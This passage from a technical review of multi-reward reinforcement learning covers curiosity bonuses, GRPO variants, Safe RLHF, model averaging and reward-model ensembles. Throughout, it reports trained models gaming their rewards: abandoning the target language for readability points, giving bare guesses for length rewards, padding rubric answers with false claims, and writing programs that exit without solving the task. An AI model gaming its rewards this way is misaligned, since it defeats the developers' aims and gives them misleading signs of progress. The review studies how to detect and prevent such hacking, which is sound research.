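Curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on everything the agent has seen. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them to it and proved that the conversion leaves the best policies unchanged. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the method gives the bonus as usual, then subtracts the full amount on the last step, adjusted for discounting. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.05 per step for 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the bonuses have a discounted total of 3.2 at the start. The deduction has to be about 8.7 to cancel them, because it comes 100 steps later and is discounted more heavily.

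In two small grid worlds, the converted bonus kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up learning. A later paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), claims that an agent that has reached an optimal policy can't hack such a bonus. But agents in complex tasks rarely reach one, and an agent that is still learning can chase the bonus before it has learned about the deduction. The converted bonus also helps only while the agent's predictions are imperfect, because a critic that predicted the deduction perfectly would estimate no advantage from exploring.

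With this method, the agent still learns from one total, although the training program has to record the bonus separately to subtract it.

### Repairs that keep the signals apart

Burda and colleagues used separate critics for task reward and curiosity. The task critic counted rewards only until the end of each game, while the curiosity critic kept counting into the next one. If the task critic had also counted across games, the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and collected it again. If the curiosity critic had stopped at the end of each game, it would have discouraged risky jumps towards unexplored rooms, because dying would have meant losing all future discoveries.

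With this arrangement the agent explored more rooms, though its average score was about the same. When both critics stopped counting reward at the end of the game, two critics did no better than one, and perhaps slightly worse. This fits the earlier point that splitting a sum changes nothing by itself. The benefit came from treating the parts differently. Giving the task critic a longer time horizon than the curiosity critic also greatly improved the score. But the actor still pursued both rewards, so separate critics alone don't stop it from playing with skulls.

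*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) separates the policies as well. One policy explores and maximises the sum of task reward and curiosity bonus. A second learns from the first one's experience but receives only the task reward. This is meant to make the choice of β matter less. But the second policy can only learn from what the first one finds, so if the explorer stays in front of a TV, neither policy learns the task. Separation also doesn't make the explorer any safer while it collects experience.

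Chen and colleagues turn the task reward into a constraint. Their agent maximises the sum of both rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy could. Since nobody knows what the best policy could earn, the program trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The first policy then maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α works like the learned penalty in the Lagrangian method described earlier. If the curious policy earns less task reward than the other one, α rises, and if it earns more, α falls. In the TV example, where the goal pays 1 and watching pays 5, the agent chooses the goal once α is above 4.

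On the map with the corridor, α fell while the agent was searching and rose after it found the reward. Across the 61 Atari games, this method had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent trained with task reward alone, compared with 49% for the ordinary bonus. It had a 59% chance of outscoring a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training. In some, such as Carnival, α fell late in training and the score jumped, a change that a fixed schedule would have missed.

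This is the best evidence here that keeping the signals apart can help. Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptation of the two-policy approach without the constraint, and it did no better than an ordinary bonus with rescaled task rewards. So the improvement seems to come from using the separate measure of task reward to control the bonus. But the constrained method only did about as well as the ordinary bonus on the games where curiosity is most useful, so it mostly prevents harm in the other games. Its gains were also less consistent when the bonus was based on prediction error. And if neither policy ever finds any task reward, both score zero, and the constraint gives the agent no reason to leave the TV.

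### People are distracted too

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a task similar to a noisy TV. Participants saw a picture with three discs below it, and clicking on a disc took them to another picture. A path of six pictures led to a prize, and wrong turns led to two traps. One disc on the path led to a region of 50 pictures with no prize. At each picture in this region, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

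Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters arranged for each person to find the same one every time. People who kept finding the 2-franc prize had a good reason to look for a better one, unlike those who kept finding the 4-franc prize.

The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back to the random region, although they had already found the best prize. The analysis covered 57 people and excluded three others from the 4-franc group because they took far more steps than average, so it may understate the distraction. Most people did know the way to the prize, since 30 of the 57 got the whole path right when they drew a map afterwards.

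The researchers then fitted models that seek novelty, surprise or information gain. An information seeker should lose interest in the random region once it has learned that the jumps are random. A surprise seeker should keep returning, because each jump remains unpredictable, with a surprise of about 3.9 (ln 50). A novelty seeker should also keep returning for a long time, because its visits are spread over 50 pictures and each stays fairly unfamiliar. The novelty model fitted best for most people, with information gain second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

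So people can be distracted much as curious agents can. But Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that their model, which has 27 adjustable settings, may summarize participants' choices well without describing what happens in their minds. Wandering also used up only participants' time and clicks. The model keeps separate values for prizes and novelty and adds them when choosing, but the rival models with a curiosity reward do too, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain keeps the two values separate.

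### Curiosity in language models

Developers train language models to reason by having them write several answers to a problem and rewarding the good ones. The answers can become more alike during training, so some researchers add a bonus for variety. Older bonuses are hard to apply here because, as *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes, there are far too many possible answers to count, while prediction error and random network distillation require extra networks. The paper instead gives an answer a larger bonus when the model's internal activity for it differs more from its activity for earlier answers.

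Another approach is to reward text that the model itself considered unlikely. This has an obvious side effect, because nonsense is unlikely too. *CDE* (2025) warns that such a bonus can lead to strange, inaccurate answers, or to a model that never settles on a good way of answering. It therefore limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward:

bonus ≤ |task reward|/κ

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and κ is 3, the bonus can be at most a third of the reward's size. A wrong answer with the largest bonus then scores −0.67, still less than the 1 for a correct answer with no bonus. But if wrong answers earn 0, they can't receive a bonus, so the model gets no encouragement to try something new on problems where all its answers are wrong, which is where it most needs to. The limit also assumes that the task reward is sound, because a trick that passes the tests can earn the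 bonus too.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines a curiosity bonus with a reward for the consistency of the model's own reasoning. That reward constrains the bonus less than an outside check would. The bonus needed its own penalty to keep a few extremely unlikely tokens (words or parts of words) from dominating it.

*CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity bonus while a model trains on a single open problem. The usual method for such problems weights each attempt by e raised to a multiple of its score. With a multiple of 10, an attempt that scores 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5, so the model may drop a promising idea before it has had time to work. *CURIO* rewards prediction error, but only at points where the model chose a token outside the few it rated most likely, while the task feedback applies everywhere. Curiosity that persists after it stops being useful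 should be less of a problem here than in a chatbot, because the user wants the best solution found and doesn't have to keep the model.

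## Training language models on several rewards at once

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so for reinforcement learning the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers usually score only the finished answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program uses the group's average score in place of a critic. It subtracts this average from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the scores to get the answer's advantage. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

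The scores come from several sources. For helpfulness and harmlessness, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose. Simple programs can check whether an answer is correct, has the right format or stays under a length limit. Another language model may grade the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover.

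*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models on seven rewards. The weights were 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without an error, 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling a reference solution and 0.20 for running faster than the reference. With these weights, a program that fails a test scores at most 0.70, and one that passes every test scores at least 0.95.

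A developer can merge such rewards at four points:

| When the rewards merge | How | What stays separate until then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Add up the weighted scores | The scores |
| At the update | Normalise each reward within the group, then add up the results | Each reward's average and spread |
| Through a constraint | Adjust a penalty until the average cost is within a limit | The cost |
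| After training | Train one model per reward, then average the models' parameters | A whole model for each reward |

### When one reward drowns out the others

Adding up the rewards is simplest, but the reward that varies most then dominates, much as the larger rewards did for robots with a single critic. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

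In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate, rewarding them for both accuracy and readability. The readability reward varied more, and one model trained with ordinary GRPO to translate English into easy Japanese stopped using Japanese characters and wrote simple English instead. One such answer scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability.

The same model behaved similarly when translating into Chinese. Before training, 15% of its translations were not in Chinese. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 69%, while normalising the rewards separately reduced it to 6%. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 33% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

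Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. The share of non-Chinese answers fell to about 1% with either method, and the judge's preference rose to 72% for GRPO and 74% for separate normalisation. Repairing the reward closed nearly all of the gap between the two methods. Separate normalisation had limited how strongly the model exploited the loophole without removing it.

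Another test combined a general quality score that favours long answers with a score for keeping to the length of a reference answer. When the rewards were normalised separately, one model's scores hardly changed, going from 5.55 to 5.51 for quality and from 0.42 to 0.44 for length. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when rewards conflict, but it could also mean that the training achieved almost nothing.

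### Two wins that count as one

Adding up the scores first can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the model writes two answers, and there are two pass-or-fail rewards, for correctness and format. The first answer fails both:

| Second answer | Total scores | Advantages from the total | Advantages from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
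| Passes both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

When the second answer passes both, it is twice as far above the average, but the spread is also twice as large, so the advantage stays the same. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out this problem in *GDPO*. Their method normalises each reward separately, as *MO-GRPO* does, and adds up the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

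Normalising each reward separately doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first two pass only one reward and the third passes only the other, so every total is 1. The normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the other. With equal weights, each answer's values add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues say their method would give non-zero advantages here.

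Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO on three tasks. In the first, small models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and its rate of correct formatting rose from 76% to 81%. The researchers also tried leaving out the division by the spread, so that advantages were ±0.5 for one win and ±1 for two, but that version never learned the format.

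In the second task, models had to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, so one model reached nearly full marks on length within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the model got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly made its answers shorter, and the share over the limit fell from 92% to 7%.

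On coding problems with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer bugs and their answers went over the length limit less often.

#### Conditions work better than weights

A developer who cares more about correctness than length can lower the weight on length, but a moderate reduction may change little. When Liu and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a larger model exceeded the length limit about as often as before. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

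Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model gets no reward for a short wrong answer. This resembles putting correctness first, but the program still adds the two rewards together. The effects of smaller changes to the weight also became more predictable under this condition.

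### Rewards that are nearly perfect already

Separate normalisation has a side effect when almost every answer earns one of the rewards. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which half are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long:

| Answers | Number | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
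| Wrong but short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

Dividing by a very small spread magnifies a rare failure, as it did for the robots with separate critics. Here the model learns to avoid the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving less weight to rewards that are already close to their maximum. The simplest version multiplies each reward's weight by the share of its maximum that the model has not yet earned. If the whole batch looked like this example, the weights would be 1/2 for correctness and 1/16 for length. The long correct answer would then have an advantage of 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26 before the final rescaling, so training would encourage it again.

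On maths problems, this version scored higher on correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although each version had only one training run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't prevent the model from losing a skill once the weight on that skill's reward has fallen, and that a reward that can never reach its maximum, perhaps because the checker is faulty, keeps a large weight. I would be reluctant to use the rule for a safety reward, because once a model was safe 99% of the time, training would do little to correct the remaining 1% of cases.

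### Rival tests of GDPO

Other groups have found smaller benefits from GDPO, or none. Hu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on four coding tests. The average scores were almost identical for the three smaller models, and GDPO scored slightly higher for the largest, at 48.9% against 47.3%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, lists normalising each reward separately among the ideas that failed.

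The worst result comes from Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*. They trained two models on correctness and length and averaged their accuracy over five sets of maths problems:

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Weighted sum of scores | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Separate normalisation without the final rescaling | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
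| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO kept nearly all the answers short but made the models much worse at maths. Separate normalisation can't fully explain this, because the version of GDPO without the final rescaling did about as well as the weighted sum. On tool use, GDPO was slightly more accurate than the weighted sum for both models tested. These results differ so much from those of Liu and colleagues that the settings probably matter as much as the method.

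The two rival methods, *CorrGRPO* and *DVAO*, both start from the ordinary weighted total and divide it by a different measure of spread, a similarity neither paper emphasises. This changes how strongly the model learns from each question, but not which of its answers to that question it learns to prefer. In the two-answer example, both methods still give a double win the same advantage as a single one. Yet each scored higher than GDPO on average in its own paper's tests. This suggests that the tie GDPO removes may matter less in practice than the balance between rewards, although developers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than those of others.

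These methods all give every token in an answer the same advantage, even if a reward depends on only a few words. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find those words. For each reward, the model reprocesses its own answer with and without the information that the checker uses, such as the required format. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of that reward's advantage. On database queries, complex instructions and tool calls, models trained this way learned faster and scored higher than models trained with the comparison methods.

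### A separate model of harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate reward and cost models for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a constraint on the cost. People ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply might be more helpful while a refusal is less harmful. People agreed with each other 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

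The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. The language model then maximised reward while the Lagrangian method described earlier adjusted the penalty on cost.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Some of this improvement must have come from the new attack questions added in the later rounds. In a more direct comparison using only answers from the first round, training on one overall preference made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

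They also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable penalty in GPT-4's evaluation. This supports adjusting the penalty during training, although a fixed penalty between the values tested might have done better.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but this was too difficult to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. This constraint is weaker because safe answers have negative costs, so four answers at −1 can offset a harmful one at +4.

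*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change different parts of this design. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original design to models that also take images as input.

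*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against training the cost model on comparisons. Even when both answers are harmless, the model must still give one a higher cost, and the paper gives examples of harmless answers that Safe RLHF's cost model classed as unsafe. The paper instead trains its cost model on labels alone and uses a fixed penalty. But Dai and colleagues had found a cost signal from a safety classifier much less effective at reducing harm, so it is not clear that dropping the comparisons is an improvement.

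### Averaging models after training

Each of the methods so far produces one model with one trade-off. To offer eleven different trade-offs between two rewards, a developer would have to train eleven models on eleven weighted sums. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained only two, one on each reward, and averaged their parameters:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models, and λ can take any value from 0 to 1. The developer can choose λ after training, much as the owner of an agent with successor features can choose the reward weights later.

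Averaging the parameters of two neural networks need not produce a network that works, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because both models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it.

They tested the method on models that summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for accuracy. The averaged models covered about the same range of trade-offs as models trained on many weighted sums of the two rewards. On a measure of distance from ideal results, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the models trained on weighted sums.

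Developers now use averaging to avoid conflicts between rewards during training, as well as to offer choices. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that a company built for its own use. When the developers trained a smaller version on two rewards together, its score for following instructions rose from 0.731 to 0.801, but its score for calling functions fell from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a third reward, for general quality, restored function calling but reduced instruction following to 0.687. They therefore trained a separate expert on each reward and merged the three, and found that the order of merging made a noticeable difference.

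However, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that joint training took less computing time than merging and performed about as well overall, although the jointly trained model became much worse at checking the steps of an argument.

Recent work has also found limits to averaging. According to *VC-Soup* (2026), models trained on inconsistent values interfere with each other when merged. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging specialists often produces sharp trade-offs because the specialists have diverged too far. It instead trains each specialist on a mixture of all the objectives, weighted towards one. This worked well for two models, but only with supervised training on example answers, not reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) argues against using the same average for every question and trains a small network to choose the mixture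 for each one.

Averaging models also doesn't guarantee any limit on harm. Nobody trained the averaged model directly, so if one specialist is careful and another is careless, a developer has to test the averaged model to find out how careful it is.

### What companies disclose

Companies have published little about how they combine rewards. Dai and colleagues note that reports on GPT-4 and Anthropic's early models mentioned using safety-related questions in this kind of training, and that Meta's Llama 2 used manually adjusted weights. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek does not divide by the spread when it scales the total reward for its V3.2 model. Omitting that step kept their own small model from learning the format. This detail doesn't show which rewards make up DeepSeek's total.

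*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* gives much more detail, including the company's three rewards, its failed attempts at joint training and the effect of the merging order. No comparable information seems to be public for the leading commercial models. Outsiders can't tell whether a very helpful answer could earn enough reward during training to offset its harmfulness without knowing the number of rewards, their weights and the rule for combining them.

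## Whether more reward channels make reward hacking harder or easier

Adding a reward channel, meaning any separately scored part of the reward, could make reward hacking harder or easier. Even when each score is right, the model can learn the wrong thing from their sum. For example, a harmful answer can earn enough reward for helpfulness to offset the penalty for harm.

More reward channels could make hacking harder because a model that cheats has to satisfy all of them. A coding model that copies someone else's fix will pass the tests, but a second channel that checks where the code came from might catch it. A designer who sees one score rise while another falls also has a reason to investigate.

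More channels could also make reward hacking easier, because every channel is a proxy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra component gives the model something new to exploit. Five proxies probably have more imperfections than one, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that strong optimisation can turn small imperfections in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

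### What the combining rule changes

Suppose an ordinary answer scores 6 on each of two channels, and a trick adds 10 on one but loses 3 on the other:

| Rule | Ordinary answer (6, 6) | Trick (16, 3) | Trick that fools both channels (16, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 19 | 32 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 3 | 16 |

The trick earns more reward than the intended behavior when the two channels' scores are added, but less when only the lower score counts. Using the lower score doesn't help in the last column, where both channels make the same mistake.

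The rule for combining scores matters even when they all come from one reward model. Some developers score each step of a model's reasoning. If they add up the scores, ten trivial steps worth 1 each can outweigh a serious error worth −5. The survey describes work that attributed much of the hacking of such rewards to this summing. Hacking fell substantially when each step's value was the lowest score still to come instead of the sum.

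Whether using the lowest score as the reward makes sense depends on why there are several channels. Five reward models for helpfulness all estimate the same objective, so they ought to agree. If one gives a much lower score, at least one of them is wrong, and using the lowest is a cautious guess. Correctness and brevity are different objectives, so their scores can differ without any error. A long, correct proof deserves its low score for brevity, but taking the minimum could give it as low a reward as a short, wrong proof. Evidence that a rule works for combining estimates of one objective is therefore weak evidence that it works for combining different objectives.

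### Several estimates of one objective

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of combining several reward estimates in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (λ times the variance of the scores).

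Suppose all five models give an honest answer a 3, while four of them give a trick a 2 and the fifth gives it a 12. The trick's mean score is 4, so it beats the honest answer when scores are averaged. It loses under both cautious rules, where the honest answer still scores 3. The trick's minimum is 2, and with λ at 0.5 and a variance of 16, its penalised score is 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −4.

The experimental results mostly matched this arithmetic. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the reward models picked the highest-scoring one. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the two cautious rules did not. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem on their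 own and prevented it when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

However, the large reward model was only a stand-in for people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which introduced this set-up, acknowledges that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. An error in the labels would affect all five models.

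In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and varied how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, for 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But more than half the time, two reward models built from different pretrained models gave their top score to different answers out of the same 16.

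Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did best. When the reward models chose among several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles with shared pretraining. Taking the minimum score was generally worse here than the other ways of combining scores, though slightly better than taking the mean in some tests with smaller models.

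Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores also requires those scores to be comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so it could add 100 to the score of every answer to a question without changing any ranking. Its score would then never be the lowest, so it would have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the models to centre their scores for each pair of answers on zero.

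Reward model ensembles did not stop the tricks that worked on every member. After training with the ensemble, models trained to be helpful wrote roughly half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague, with few numbers, when it was for factual accuracy. Training pushes a model towards answers far from the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reflect uncertainty about borderline cases but underestimate it for these distant answers, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

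Later work has mostly cut the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network, and others whose parameters developers average into one model. Both methods may reduce the variety that made the ensembles useful.

### Several objectives held at a threshold

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement.

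Training on either reward alone raised the quality measure at first and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the proxy point. The best combination of values for the two rewards differed from the proxy points found separately, and they attribute this difference to the correlation between the rewards. A designer therefore can't assume that the safe level for each reward alone will still be safe when the rewards are combined.

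Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its proxy point instead of maximizing it. The weights adjust as in the Lagrangian method but can also become negative, which pushes a reward back down when it overshoots. This method beat a fixed weighted sum that used the best weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

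The method needs some access to the true objective to find the thresholds. Searching for them during a single training run saved computation but still required repeated checks against the quality measure. If people judged quality, they would have to provide new ratings as the model changed.

### Easy rewards and hard rewards

A summed reward can fail even when every channel measures what it should. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to solve maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between the 35th and 40th updates, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined gain of about 0.70 in format and length more than offset the loss of 0.17 in accuracy. Verma describes the same pattern in an agent with a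 five-part reward, whose scores for good working habits kept rising after its accuracy began to fall.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight on any reward that is lagging, unstable or not improving. Average accuracy on three sets of maths problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjustable ones. But the average of all three scores was higher with fixed weights (75.4) than with adjustable ones (66.8), so choosing a model by that average would have favoured the one that was much worse at maths.

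Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this is more than bad luck. Suppose a careful attempt at a problem is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a bare guess is always short and correct 10% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each:

careful attempt = 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01

bare guess = 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10

The model learns to guess, even though the guess is wrong nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues show that in a simplified version of GRPO, this happens however the model behaved at the start. Their result covers every rule that treats the two reward channels alike and gives some credit for satisfying only one. It assumes that even a model that tries sometimes misses the hard reward, and that the two rewards don't always come together.

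They then trained real models on maths problems with correctness and one of two easy rewards. The first was for answers under 200 tokens. The second imitated a faulty checker by rewarding any negative number, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved within four tries:

| Training reward | Short answers, smaller model | Short answers, larger model | Negative answers, smaller model | Negative answers, larger model |
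|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Lowest score | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian method | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Separate normalisation | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Easy reward only if correct | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

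Training with the minimum did badly. The minimum gives no credit for a short wrong answer, but it also gives none for a long correct one, so a model that reasons carefully gets no reward until it also learns to be brief. The larger model settled on bare guesses of about nine tokens, which were both short and correct 20.5% of the time. The same model reached 33.2% when it got the easy reward only for correct answers, so training with the minimum missed a policy that scored higher even on the minimum. This failure differs from the one in the ensembles, where all the scores were wrong at the same time.

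Giving the easy reward a smaller weight was unreliable because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group. If a model writes eight wrong answers and one of them is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the reward for brevity is 1 or 0.1. Hard problems produce many groups like this. The Lagrangian row, which is adapted from the approach of Moskovitz and colleagues, shows that adjustable weights don't guarantee safety either.

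The last row uses the same condition that Liu and colleagues put on their length reward:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × easy)/(1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. The careful attempt in the earlier example is then worth about 0.51 and the guess 0.10. The models' answers still became 33–44% shorter than when only correctness was rewarded. Results were similar for programming, where models trained on the sum had learned to write programs that ran fast, or stopped at once, without solving the problem.

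Li and colleagues chose extra rewards that were easy to earn, so the table shows how badly adding rewards together can fail, not how often it fails. Their rule also relies entirely on the correctness check, so a copied repair could still earn the full reward.

### Rubrics with dozens of criteria

If the number of channels alone protected against hacking, rubrics should be hard to hack. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed rubrics with an average of about 26 criteria per question. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions while another language model, the verifier, checked each criterion. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers, but its judgments were not used in training.

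At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the model had just learned to satisfy were rejected by all three panel members. With a weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

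The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. This matters for combining verifiers, because taking the minimum of their scores fails when they have similar weaknesses.

A better verifier also didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

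About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on errors or other things it should avoid. A model can satisfy the first kind of criterion by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and contained more false claims as training went on. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they trained only one model in each setting, but one would expect this pattern if the shortage of criteria on what to avoid were the problem.

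### What happens to attributes left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a theorem about proxies that omit some of what a person cares about. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot maximises a proxy that rises with each of some of these attributes and omits the rest.

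If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed one, and get a higher score.

The main theorem is that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes. It needs three assumptions:

- The robot goes on optimising until the proxy approaches its maximum.
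- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and can't go below 0, and the proxy is the sum of the attributes it includes:

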